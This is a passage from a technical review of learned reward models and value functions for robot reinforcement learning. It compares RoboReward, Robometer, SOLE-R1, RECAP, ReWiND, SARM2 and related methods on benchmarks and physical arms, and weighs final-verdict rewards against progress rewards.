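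Demonstration videos that have been relabelled or shortened to serve as examples of failure still show a skilled operator moving smoothly. A policy in training fumbles, knocks things over and gets stuck in ways that no demonstration contains, so a reward model trained on the edited videos may recognise those artificial failures but miss real ones.

### RoboReward's five scores

RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues released in January 2026, scores the final state of an attempt on a five-level scale. The examples here are for an instruction to put a mug upright on a blue plate.

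| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change | The robot moved a spoon |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change | The mug is slightly nearer the plate |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet | The mug is beside the plate |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet | The mug is on the plate but tilted |
| 5 | Every requirement met | The mug is upright on the plate |

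To make new instructions for a successful video, the team used a chain of general models:

1. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model from OpenAI, describes the objects and the robot's actions from one frame per second.
2. It plans a different way of falling short for each score from 1 to 4.
3. A small text model writes an instruction to match each score.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and scores against the video, and the software discards inconsistent sets.

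The software also cuts each video at several points and checks the resulting scores in the same way. This process is too slow to run while a robot trains, so Lee and colleagues used its output, together with RoboArena's human scores, to train 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL that give a score directly. The training set has 45,072 examples.

They also built a test set, RoboRewardBench, with 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot. None of its original task descriptions appear in the training data, and a person checked every example. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the model's score and the correct one:

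$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{r}_i - r_i|$$

If the five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The table shows nine of the 22 models tested. The overall figure gives each source dataset equal weight.

| Rank | Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
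| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 16 | Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The test probably favours GPT-5 mini and the models trained on its output. GPT-5 mini helped generate the synthetic examples and filtered out those that conflicted with its own assessments, and the people checking the test set saw its explanation beside each score. This advantage can't fully explain its high rank, because it also beat the larger GPT-5 on RoboArena, where people originally assigned the scores.

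The ranking also includes no models released after December 2025. Google has since released Robotics-ER 1.6 and ER 2, so these figures don't show that today's general models are worse than specialised ones.

Lee and colleagues tested how much the synthetic failures mattered by retraining the 4-billion-parameter model without them:

| Training data | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
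| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any synthetic failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

They conclude that a general reward model needs synthetic failures, because RoboArena's real ones cover only one type of robot. Without synthetic failures, the average error across the 23 test datasets rises sharply, but the failures in 22 of those datasets are themselves synthetic. On RoboArena, the only one with real failures, the synthetic examples made practically no difference. It is therefore unclear whether they help a model recognise real failures on other robots.

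### RoboReward on a physical arm

The team next used the rewards to train a WidowX, a small and fairly cheap arm. They started with a policy that had learned many tasks by imitation. The policy produces each movement by gradually refining random noise, and the reinforcement learning algorithm, DSRL, learns which noise to start from. This is much easier than learning to control the arm from scratch.

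Training lasted 6,000 steps for each reward, which is at least 86 attempts of up to 70 steps. The person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure at the end of each attempt, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
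| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly produced a useful policy on both tasks. Its lead over Google's model on the monkey task, 10 successes to 2, is unlikely to be chance. The comparison with the human reward is much less certain, because two equally good policies tested 20 times each would still show a gap as large as the one between 50% and 75% about one time in five. The paper also reports no repeated training runs on the arm, and two runs with the same reward can produce different policies.

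RoboReward's training data included neither task, but it did include the WidowX arm. Nearly 4,000 of the training examples came from BridgeData, a WidowX dataset that also supplied the starting policy's demonstrations. The result is good evidence that the model can judge new tasks on a robot it was trained on, but weaker evidence that it can do so on other robots.

### Robometer's comparisons

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues released Robometer in March 2026 and presented it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July. They argue that training on progress scores wastes most failed attempts. In a successful demonstration, the middle frame can count as 50% progress. No such rule works for a robot that picks up a marker, drops it and tries again, and labelling every frame by hand is expensive.

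Robometer starts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. During training, it receives an instruction and two videos, both cut down to eight frames so that length gives no clue to quality. It learns to make three predictions:

- **Progress** in each frame of the first video. In a successful demonstration, the label for frame *t* of *T* is *t*/*T*. A video of the wrong task gets 0 throughout, and an unscored failure gets no progress label.
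- **Success**, the probability that the task is complete in each frame of the first video.
- **Preference**, the probability that the first video satisfies the instruction better than the second.

The preference loss is the same binary cross-entropy that trains a success classifier, with a label of 1 if the first video is better and 0 if the second is. Training minimises the sum of the three losses, $L = L_{\text{prog}} + L_{\text{succ}} + L_{\text{pref}}$. After training, the robot needs only one video. Each progress score depends only on frames up to that moment, so the scores can serve as a live reward.

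Labelling progress by time is inaccurate when an operator keeps recording after finishing the task. For each dataset, the team watched ten videos and marked where the task ended, which took about two minutes. In one dataset, the task ended only 70% of the way through the recording. Where the endings varied too much, the team used the videos only for comparisons.

The full training set has about 1.06 million videos, covering 21 types of robot and some people, but few show physical robots failing. The datasets that mix good and bad attempts contribute about 140,000 videos, and roughly 102,000 of those are simulated. The remaining 38,000 or so, less than 4% of the full set, come from physical robots.

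### Does it recognise a bad attempt?

The team tested reward models on robots in six new settings at three institutions. People had rated each attempt as failed, suboptimal or successful. Kendall's τ measures how well a model's final scores reproduce that order. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so with no ties, a τ of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order. The table also gives the value-order correlation (VOC), which uses only successful attempts.

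| Model | VOC | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| GVL, with GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward, with Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B, without a goal image | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer, full training set | 0.94 | 0.64 |

TOPReward's 0.40 is far below the 0.942 its developers reported with the same Qwen model. However, Liang and colleagues used different videos and ordinary rather than rank correlation, and their prompt format may also have differed.

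RoboReward gives only whole-number scores, so it probably produces more ties, which add nothing to τ. Each model also came first on its own developers' test. In the fairest comparison, where models of the same size were trained on the same data, Robometer did better on both tests, with an error of 0.75 on RoboRewardBench against 0.85 for RoboReward 4B.

Retraining Robometer without some of its ingredients shows where the improvement came from. With progress and success labels alone, τ was 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. VOC stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout, so a model can track a successful attempt almost perfectly and still be poor at recognising a bad one.

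### Robometer on a physical arm

Liang and colleagues used Robometer to train a Franka arm to take a bowl out of a cluttered dish rack and put it on the table. The arm started with π0, a general robot policy that already succeeded in 20% of trials. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment, DSRL adjusted the noise from which the policy generated each movement. Robometer's progress estimate supplied the reward at every step, and the attempt ended when Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeded 0.6. A person still had to put the bowl back between attempts.

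After about 40 minutes of training, the policy succeeded in 85% of 20 trials, compared with 55% when trained with RoboReward 4B. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the arm moved the wrong object, which also ended the attempt early.

In a longer task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. A vision-language model split the task into two instructions, and the reward model's output determined when the robot moved to the second. Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. RoboReward often marked the first step complete when the corn had fallen near the pot, so the robot moved on to the lid too soon.

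On the bowl task, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 17 successes against 11 about one time in twelve. The two-stage result, 14 against 4, is much stronger evidence of a difference. Both comparisons also put RoboReward at some disadvantage. RoboReward's own tests on a robot arm used the larger version, and only to score each attempt at the end. These comparisons used the smaller version and also relied on it to determine when to stop.

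### Comparing two moments

VLAC, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in September 2025, compares two frames from the same attempt and outputs the change in progress between them as a number from −1 to 1. The same network can also serve as the policy that produces the robot's actions. Zhai and colleagues report that the success rate on four physical tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts.

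In unfamiliar scenes, VLAC did much worse as a failure detector. Liang and colleagues tested several models on 100 recorded attempts by a Franka arm, 70 of which had failed. Averaged over seven tasks, VLAC flagged 95% of the failures but accepted only 10% of the successes. GPT-5 mini accepted every success but flagged only 20% of the failures. Robometer was more balanced, flagging 77% of the failures and accepting 70% of the successes.

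Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained three separate models from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. One chooses which of two frames is closer to the goal, another estimates progress, and the third gives a yes-or-no answer. The training videos came from 24 sources. Labeling them took little effort because the team took eleven evenly spaced frames from each video and assumed that later frames showed more progress.

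The extra training reduced the average error in estimated progress from 0.378 to 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test frames were spaced as evenly as the training frames, always answering 0.5 would give a smaller average error, 0.273. A constant answer would be useless as a reward, though, and Wu and colleagues found that their model's estimates improved policies in simulation. On four physical tasks, they used the estimates to decide which recorded actions a policy should copy most strongly. This policy beat plain imitation on all four, but the robots did not learn by trial and error.

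### Learning from scratch with SOLE-R1

The policies in the WidowX and Franka experiments could already do their tasks occasionally. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, March 2026) sets a harder test. Its robots start with random movements and no demonstrations, and their only reward is the model's estimate of progress. A random policy reaches many states that no demonstrator would, so the reward model has more chances to be wrong.

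SOLE-R1 takes the instruction, the first frame, several recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short text about what has changed, whether the change helps and what remains to be done, then gives a new estimate from −100 to 100. The reward is this estimate, clipped to a fixed range and rescaled. Because generating the text takes time, the software can query the model less often than the robot acts and fill in the rewards between queries.

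To teach the model to write these explanations, Schroeder and colleagues needed videos with known changes. They inserted random movements into simulated demonstrations and sometimes steered the arm back afterwards. At each step *t*, the simulator gives the distance *a<sub>t</sub>* from the gripper to the object and the distance *b<sub>t</sub>* from the object to its goal. A weighted average of the two is turned into progress:

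$$y_t = (1-\beta)\,a_t + \beta\, b_t, \qquad v_t = \frac{\max(y) - y_t}{\max(y) - \min(y)}$$

Suppose β is 0.5, the gripper starts 20 cm from a mug and the mug starts 40 cm from its shelf. The average of the two distances, *y*, is 30 cm at the start and 0 at the end. When the gripper reaches the mug, *y* is 20 cm, so progress is one third. A program describes each change in a sentence, for example that the gripper has moved closer to the mug while the mug has stayed still, and a vision-language model rewords these sentences to vary them. Real videos don't come with these distances, so the team measured progress by time and reversed some sections to show progress being lost.

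This produced 1.2 million explanations from 41,000 videos. The team added general spatial reasoning exercises, such as spotting the difference between two pictures, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to imitate the answers.

Imitation puts little weight on the progress estimate, because it is only a few tokens at the end of a long response. A second stage therefore uses reinforcement learning on the reward model itself. The model writes several responses to the same video, and each earns up to 0.5 for following the format and up to 1.5 for accuracy. The accuracy part falls exponentially as the estimate *p̂* moves away from the correct value *p*:

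$$r_{\text{acc}} = \alpha\, e^{-|\hat{p}-p|/\tau}$$

Schroeder and colleagues tested SOLE-R1 on 40 tasks in four simulators and on one physical robot. It trained successful policies on 24 of them, while strong comparison models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on fewer than ten. It also beat Robometer and RoboReward. These results are the best evidence so far that a robot can learn an unfamiliar task from a reward model alone, although SOLE-R1 failed on 16 of the tasks. The simulated results average three training runs. Each physical task had only one run, so those results can show that learning is possible but not how often it would work.

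### How far one model reaches

No reward model is yet about equally accurate on every robot, as a single model for all robots would need to be. RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error on RoboRewardBench, but its error was 1.394 on videos of two arms handling a towel. Always answering 3 would have produced a smaller error if the scores were evenly mixed. On a dataset of coffee-making, toasting and dish-sorting, RoboReward 8B ranked eighth with an error of 0.890, compared with 0.495 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. General models vary just as much. Gemini 3 Pro's error ranged from 0.37 on one pick-and-place dataset to 1.491 on a set where a robot pushes and turns objects without grasping them. An engineer therefore can't infer a model's accuracy on a new robot from its average error.

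Most of the evidence also comes from short tasks. Lee and colleagues describe RoboReward as a model for short tasks and leave longer ones to future work. Robometer receives only a few frames from a long attempt, so it can miss an important event between them. When Liang and colleagues gave it the instruction "make coffee", its progress estimate stalled and sometimes fell. The estimate rose steadily only when they spelled out steps such as picking up the pod and closing the lid. Someone therefore still has to write part of the task description that a general model was supposed to make unnecessary.

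Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no information about contact forces or how firmly the gripper holds an object, and may miss a failure until its effects become visible. For example, a peg jammed halfway into a hole could look much like one still sliding in. Training on more robot videos won't fix this, because the camera can't capture the missing information.

Training on the robot's own failures can correct some of the errors. On RoboFAC, a collection of about 10,700 mostly failed attempts at 16 tasks, Robometer's τ rose from 0.436 to 0.786 after eight hours of extra training on one graphics card. The original Qwen model reached only 0.067 with the same method, so Robometer benefited greatly from its earlier training on a million videos. But the engineer still had to supply thousands of labeled failures, the kind of work a universal reward model was meant to remove.

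## Learning a value function from labelled robot experience

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, has people judge only the outcome of each attempt. Anyone can see in a second whether a robot has folded a shirt, but finding the moment at which a failed attempt went wrong takes much longer, because the two arms receive 50 commands a second, or 10,000 in the 200 seconds allowed. From many labelled attempts, a value function learns which moments led to success and which to failure. Stopping a robot from folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down took 1,200 attempts, each with an outcome label.

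Earlier work required more human input. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had people draw a curve for each recording showing how well the robot was doing at each moment. They trained a reward model on these sketches and used it to score all the robot's old recordings, including those of other tasks, so a policy could learn the new task without further robot time. Some of the policies outperformed human operators. But every new task needed new curves, and two people may well disagree about how high the curve should be when a shirt is half folded, though they are much less likely to disagree about whether it is folded.

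### Counting down to success

The clock can replace the hand-drawn curve. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 at every step until it succeeds, with no discount. If it succeeds at step *T*, the rewards still to come at step *t* add up to −(*T* − *t*). The value of a state is the average of this sum over all the attempts that pass through it:

$$V(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\text{steps left until success} \mid s]$$

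Every frame of a successful recording has a known *T* − *t*, so the training labels require no annotation beyond marking the attempt as successful.

For example, a robot might usually seat a peg in six steps but take ten in one recorded attempt because the peg slips on the fourth. The table compares the labels from this recording with the values a network would learn from many attempts if slips are rare.

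| Steps taken | Event | Label from this recording | Learned value | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | −10 | −6 | |
| 1 | | −9 | −5 | +1 |
| 2 | | −8 | −4 | +1 |
| 3 | Peg above the hole | −7 | −3 | +1 |
| 4 | Peg slips | −6 | −6 | −3 |
| 5 | | −5 | −5 | +1 |
| 6 | | −4 | −4 | +1 |
| 7 | Peg above the hole again | −3 | −3 | +1 |
| 8 | | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| 9 | | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 10 | Peg seated | 0 | 0 | +1 |

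The labels rise by 1 at every step, including the slip, so labels from this recording alone would not reveal the mistake. The network learns a value of −3 for the peg above the hole because most attempts that reach that point finish three steps later. The slip then appears as a drop in value from −3 to −6.

The advantage of an action measures how much better things went than expected:

$$A_t = r_t + V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

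It is 0 for nine of the ten steps and −1 − 6 + 3 = −4 for the step with the slip. The attempt took four steps more than the usual six, and the value function correctly assigns all four extra steps to the slip.

A failed attempt has no steps left until success, so Amin and colleagues end it with a large penalty:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

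The human's judgment of success or failure determines which of the first two lines applies. Suppose half of the attempts from some position succeed after 10 steps, the other half fail after 10, and the penalty for failure is 100. The value of that position is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−110), or −60. The distance that Hartikainen and colleagues learned would be 10, because it averages only the attempts that reach the goal.

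### Rewarding the fall in predicted steps

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, used predicted steps both as a reward and as a success detector. They trained PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on recorded demonstrations, teaching it to copy the operator's actions and to predict how many steps remained until the goal. The model gives a probability for each possible number of steps. If *d*(*o*, *g*) is the average under those probabilities for picture *o* and goal *g*, the reward is

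$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g)$$

With perfect predictions, each good step in the table would receive a reward of 1 and the slip would receive −3. The attempt counts as a success once *d* falls to a very small number of steps. The team found this threshold much more reliable than training the model to answer a separate yes-or-no question about success, perhaps because every frame of a recording helps train the model to predict *d*.

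Human judgement comes from demonstrations collected before the robot practises, paired with goals that the operator actually reached. People provide no success labels during practice. A frozen copy of the trained model supplies the rewards, while another copy serves as the policy and keeps learning. The frozen copy can compute rewards after an attempt ends, so a slow model does not delay the robot. The success check runs in the background on the latest image and may skip frames.

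The main physical task was to push coloured blocks around a table, following instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". The team ran three experiments of about 20 hours each, with three or four robots overseen by one person, who shuffled the blocks every few minutes and put back any that fell off. Success rose from about 62% to about 87%, although practice added only around 3% more episodes of this kind. Policies that had seen a fifth of the demonstrations and then practised did far better than policies that imitated four fifths of them.

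The team then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which appeared in none of the robot demonstrations and tends to spin when pushed off-centre. About eight hours of practice on two robots raised the success rate from 63% to 85%. Much of this ability to handle a new object probably comes from PaLI's earlier training on pictures and text. In simulated block-pushing, a reward model built on PaLI and trained on 20% of the demonstrations produced better policies than one built on separately trained vision and language networks and trained on 80%.

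A simulated two-armed robot also had to put a peg in a socket. The predicted number of steps followed its mistakes closely, rising when the robot dropped the peg, staying high when it picked the peg up at an angle that made insertion impossible, and falling when it dropped the peg again and could start afresh. But the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the team had to add a bonus based on the simulator's true state. A physical robot would need something like a switch to detect this. The team also built a physical version of the task, where a policy trained on demonstrations succeeded reasonably often, but they ran out of time to complete the practice stage.

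Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that success can peak and then fall if practice continues. They suspect that the policy over-optimises the reward, but they have not established the cause. The demonstrations contain few real failures, so the predictions are least reliable when the robot gets into trouble that no operator encountered.

### Sorting actions into better and worse than expected

RECAP, the method that Amin and colleagues introduced, uses the value function to sort recorded actions. Each round has four steps:

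1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label the outcomes, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. The value function learns from every attempt and demonstration of the task so far.
3. Software calculates the advantage of each action by looking 50 steps ahead, or one second.
4. The policy trains on all the recorded actions, each with a tag marking its advantage as positive or negative. When the robot next attempts the task, the software always supplies the positive tag.

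Over 50 steps, the advantage is the sum of the rewards plus the change in value. If the value function predicts 400 steps left at the start and 320 at the end, one second later, the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, and the advantage is +30. If the second prediction is 380 instead, the advantage is −30.

The value function starts from a vision-language model with 670 million parameters and first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each picture and instruction, it outputs a probability for each of 201 values between −1 and 0. The team divides the number of steps by the length of the longest episode of that task, because making an espresso takes far longer than picking up a cup.

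Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold for a positive tag, which need not be zero, so that about 40% of the robot's recorded actions pass. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they let only about 10% pass, which favours speed. They always tag actions from human corrections as positive, assuming that an expert's corrections are good.

If the value function makes mistakes, using it to label recorded actions as good or bad is probably safer than using it as a reward. A policy whose reward is the change in value can seek out any camera image in which the value function wrongly rates the task as nearly finished. Under RECAP, the same error tags some bad actions as positive, and the policy copies them more often, but it can only copy actions that a person or an earlier policy has taken. In the next round, people label the resulting attempts as failures,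 and the value function learns to rate those images lower.

Amin and colleagues applied RECAP to tasks much longer than most in this field. The robot had to fold 11 kinds of clothing, make espresso with a commercial machine, and assemble, label and stack cardboard boxes. The final policy completed more than twice as many espressos and difficult garments per hour as the same policy before it learned from its own attempts, with about half the failures. Its success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, for which the team measured success on button-up shirts. In the collar experiment, two rounds of 600 attempts brought the success rate to 97% without any human corrections. People judged success in these tests, so the rates do not depend on the value function's estimates.

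The experiments do not isolate the value function's contribution. When the team used the same recordings and values with two other learning algorithms, the policy folded far fewer garments per hour, so performance depends heavily on how the policy uses the values. None of the comparisons changed the source of reward. RECAP relied on people for resets as well as for labels and corrections.

### Running the video backwards

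General reward models get examples of failure by playing part of a successful video backwards, a trick that comes from *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). If the video stops as the gripper closes on a cup and then runs in reverse, the robot seems to reach for the cup, lose it and back away.

ReWiND predicts progress as a share of the task, so frame *t* of a video with *T* frames has the label *t*/*T*. For each training example, it picks a random frame *i*, keeps the video up to that point, and appends the preceding *k* frames in reverse order, along with their labels. With ten frames, a cut at frame 6 and three rewound frames, the model receives frames 1 to 6 followed by frames 5, 4 and 3. The labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A model trained only on forward videos could score well by counting frames, but counting gives the wrong labels for the rewound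 frames. ReWiND also gives the network position information only for the first frame. In videos that do not match the instruction, every frame is labelled 0.

The model learned from about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own workspace, and from about 356,000 recordings in the Open X-Embodiment collection. The robot then practised new tasks from a written instruction alone. Zhang and colleagues report that this made a physical two-armed robot's policies five times better.

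A person still reported each success, and the policy received a bonus for it. Unlike Ghasemipour and colleagues, the team could not use a threshold on the progress score to detect success, because scores for unfamiliar tasks covered different ranges. One completed task might peak at 0.6 and another at 0.9. The team saw little to gain from automating success detection, since someone had to reset the scene anyway.

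Reversed videos also leave out much of what happens in a real failure. In a reversed video of a lift, the gripper lowers the cup to where it started, whereas a dropped cup tips over and rolls. Some reversed sequences are physically impossible, such as coffee flowing up into a jug. Zhang and colleagues argue that these do no harm, because the robot will never produce them and so will never be rewarded for them. That is reasonable, but it does not address failures like the rolling cup, which the robot can cause but the training videos do not show.

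### Dividing the task into stages

Time labels can also be inaccurate when the robot makes no mistakes. One operator may take 20 seconds to flatten a shirt and 20 to fold it, while another takes 5 to flatten it and 20 to fold it. The shirt is then flat 50% of the way through one recording and 20% of the way through the other. Stage-aware models avoid this by having people mark where each stage ends, so that a flat shirt always counts as the same amount of progress. *SARM* (2025) used this approach to learn a continuous progress curve from camera images. Earlier, DrS had needed the simulator's true state to identify the stages, and REDS had learned a reward that rises in steps.

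SARM's weakness is that every new task needs its own annotation. *SARM2*, released in June 2026, shares one set of stages among many tasks. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 21 basic actions, such as pulling, pushing and pouring, cover more than 90% of the time in 200 hours of recordings from 100 tasks. One network takes about six seconds of video and classifies the current action as one of these 21 or none of them. This classification determines which parts of a second network estimate how much of the task remains, so pouring and folding do not have to share the same parameters.

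On recordings of ten tasks, SARM2's mean squared error was 0.020 on a scale of length 1, or a typical error of about 0.14. Without the network that identifies the action, the mean squared error was 0.034. On the five more ordinary tasks, SARM2's error was 0.006, and the general reward models TOPReward and Robometer had errors four to six times as large. SARM2 had a considerable advantage because it had trained on other recordings of the same ten tasks. But even after extra training on those tasks, Robometer, which is about 20 times the size of SARM2, only came close to a version of ReWiND trained from scratch.

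Chen, Zheng and colleagues then used SARM2's scores to reward two policies at every step. Success rose from 58% to 100% on folding shorts and from 50% to 90% on cleaning a whiteboard. Before the robots could practise without further labels, people had to annotate about 100 attempts by the first policy, so that the reward model was trained on the kinds of mistakes that policy made.

### When elapsed time is the wrong label

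If a robot fumbles with a bottle from second 12 to second 18 of a 30-second attempt, a progress label based on elapsed time rises from 40% to 60% even though the robot makes no progress. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this problem, released in October 2026. It contains 3,156 recordings, totalling about 15.7 hours, of a robot turning parcels over or scanning and storing medicine bottles. People marked the task stages and the exact frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped bottle.

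The benchmark's labels assign each stage a fixed share of the task's progress, and progress rises evenly within a stage unless there is an error. During an error, progress falls at the rate it was rising before, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below zero. It then rises fast enough to reach the stage's final value by the stage's last frame. For example, if a 30-frame stage runs from 0.2 to 0.5, progress normally rises by 0.01 per frame. If the robot loses its grip for five frames after the tenth, progress rises to 0.30, falls to 0.25, and then rises by about 0.017 per frame to reach 0.5 in the remaining 15 frames. The rate of decline is a convention, since a dropped bottle may undo one second of work or ten seconds.

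A value function can often fix time labels by averaging them, as it did for the slipped peg, but it needs enough attempts that pass through the same states with and without the error. The scaling of the labels also matters. SARM2 divides the steps left by the length of the same attempt, which gives −(*T* − *t*)/*T*. This equals *t*/*T* − 1, the elapsed-time label shifted down by 1. In the peg example, the state just before the slip is labelled −0.5 in a normal six-step attempt, and the state just after it is labelled −0.6 in the ten-step one. The network therefore learns a drop of only a tenth of the scale, unless the dropped peg makes the scene look as it did at the start. RECAP divides by the same number for every attempt at a task, so the slip still lowers the value by the equivalent of half a normal attempt.

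Pauses cause a different problem. If operators often stop for two seconds to check the peg before pushing it in, the value function estimates that a peg above the hole is two seconds further from success than it needs to be. This estimate is correct for the operators, but a policy that doesn't pause will appear to make unusually good progress each time it passes that point.

Wang and colleagues also question how models turn a distribution into a single number. If a bottle looks the same before and after scanning, a network may put half its probability on 0.3 and half on 0.7. The average, 0.5, matches neither possibility. Their model, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier frames and picks the peak nearest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, its average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 when they took the median of the same distributions. The choice of method matters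 most for monitoring progress. Ghasemipour and colleagues and the RECAP team both take the average, which is right for a value function because the expected number of steps left is by definition an average over the possibilities.

The benchmark explains well what is wrong with time labels but does not measure how much harm they do, because REMORA and its main competitor, SARM, both learned from the corrected labels. SARM's error on the bottle task was 3.5 points, only slightly larger than REMORA's, and its scores matched the order of the labels better. Only 26 of the 316 test recordings contain a mistake, 25 of them from the bottle task, and every recording ends in success. No policy has trained on the resulting scores. Still, the argument against time labels affects how to read other results. For instance, value-order correlation penalizes a model that correctly lowers its estimate when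 the robot drops something.

### Judging a policy by its own past

A value function learned from recordings predicts how well the policies and people in those recordings would do, which may differ from how well the current policy would do. Suppose the robot has always needed 50 steps to free a jammed peg, but the latest policy has learned to do it in 10. The old value function will still count a jam as a 50-step delay, so it will rate any quick approach that risks a jam too low.

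A policy can improve despite this circularity by favouring actions that turned out better than its predecessor's average, and judging that requires only the predecessor's values. Amin and colleagues cite a proof that such a policy is at least as good as the one before, provided the values are accurate and the policy uses them in a particular way. They then collect new attempts and retrain the value function, each time starting from the original pretrained network instead of the previous round's because they found that this helps prevent errors from building up. Progress can still be uneven. On the box task, the number of boxes the robot completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice the starting level after the second.

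Ghasemipour and colleagues freeze the reward model so that the training target stays fixed. The model continues to estimate how soon the original demonstrators would have finished the task, and the policy receives more reward for reaching states that they handled well. This keeps the policy in familiar states, but a better route through unfamiliar ones may receive no reward.

The errors that are hardest to correct involve actions that nobody has tried. If the robot has never pulled a jammed peg out, every recording of a jam ends in failure, and the value function learns to predict failure whenever a peg jams. The policy then learns to avoid jams, so it produces even fewer recordings that could correct the prediction. More outcome labels will not fix this, because they would accurately record the same failures. Amin and colleagues rely partly on chance variation in the policy to find new solutions,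 and partly on the operator, who can take over and pull the peg out.

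## Whether a final yes or no is enough or progress must be rewarded

RECAP's robots get one human verdict per attempt, and HIL-SERL's get a 1 when a classifier accepts the result and a 0 otherwise. Robometer and SOLE-R1 instead supply a reward at every step, according to how far the task has come. The usual names for these choices, sparse and dense reward, run together three questions that an engineer can answer separately:

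- Is the score a plain yes or no, or does it have grades in between?
- Does the robot receive it once, at the end of the attempt, or at every step?
- Does it come from a person or the true state of the world, or from a learned model that can be wrong?

RoboReward gives a graded score only at the end. In their first attempt at putting a nut on a peg, Gumbsch and colleagues used a yes-or-no reward at every step. An experiment that changes both the type of reward and its timing can't show which change mattered.

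### The case for a final verdict

A final verdict is easy to check. An engineer can watch 100 recorded attempts and count the detector's mistakes.

A final yes-or-no reward also leaves the method to the robot. *AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, October 2026) trained a simulated arm on all 20 tasks of a standard assembly board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including inserting pegs and connectors, meshing gears and threading nuts. The policy receives 1 when the part is within a millimetre of its assembled position, minus a small penalty for large, fast or forceful movements, and the reward doesn't specify any assembly steps.

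The policy found methods that an engineer might not have thought to reward. When it picks up an 8 mm peg by the middle, it drops the peg and grasps it again near one end, which leaves enough of the peg exposed to go all the way in. A common progress reward, which rewards the robot for keeping its gripper close to the centre of the part, would fall when the robot let go and stay slightly lower afterwards, because the better grasp is farther from the centre. The *AlphaNIST* project page adds that a two-fingered gripper may need methods quite unlike those natural to a human hand.

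### The case for rewarding progress

A robot that never succeeds by chance learns nothing from a final yes or no. Suppose a policy that moves at random seats the peg once in 10,000 attempts. At 360 attempts an hour, the first success takes about 28 hours on average. Until then, every attempt has a return of 0, so the algorithm has no basis for favoring any action over another. After a success, the algorithm still has to determine which of the 100 or so steps mattered.

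In AlphaNIST, Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each of 20 tasks. With only the binary reward, the policies for threading an M4 nut, inserting a 4 mm peg and inserting a small rod succeeded at most 0.3% of the time from random starting positions, mainly because the parts are hard to pick up. With added rewards for reaching the part and aligning it, the M4 nut policy succeeded 45% of the time, the lowest rate among the 20 policies.

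The binary reward still had the higher average over the 20 separate policies, 81.4% compared with 78.3% with the progress terms. If the three failed tasks contributed almost nothing to that average, the other 17 averaged about 96%, better than the best policy trained with the progress terms (93.6%). In these runs, the binary reward seems to have either worked very well or failed completely, while the progress terms gave more even results but a lower average.

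### Rewarding changes in progress

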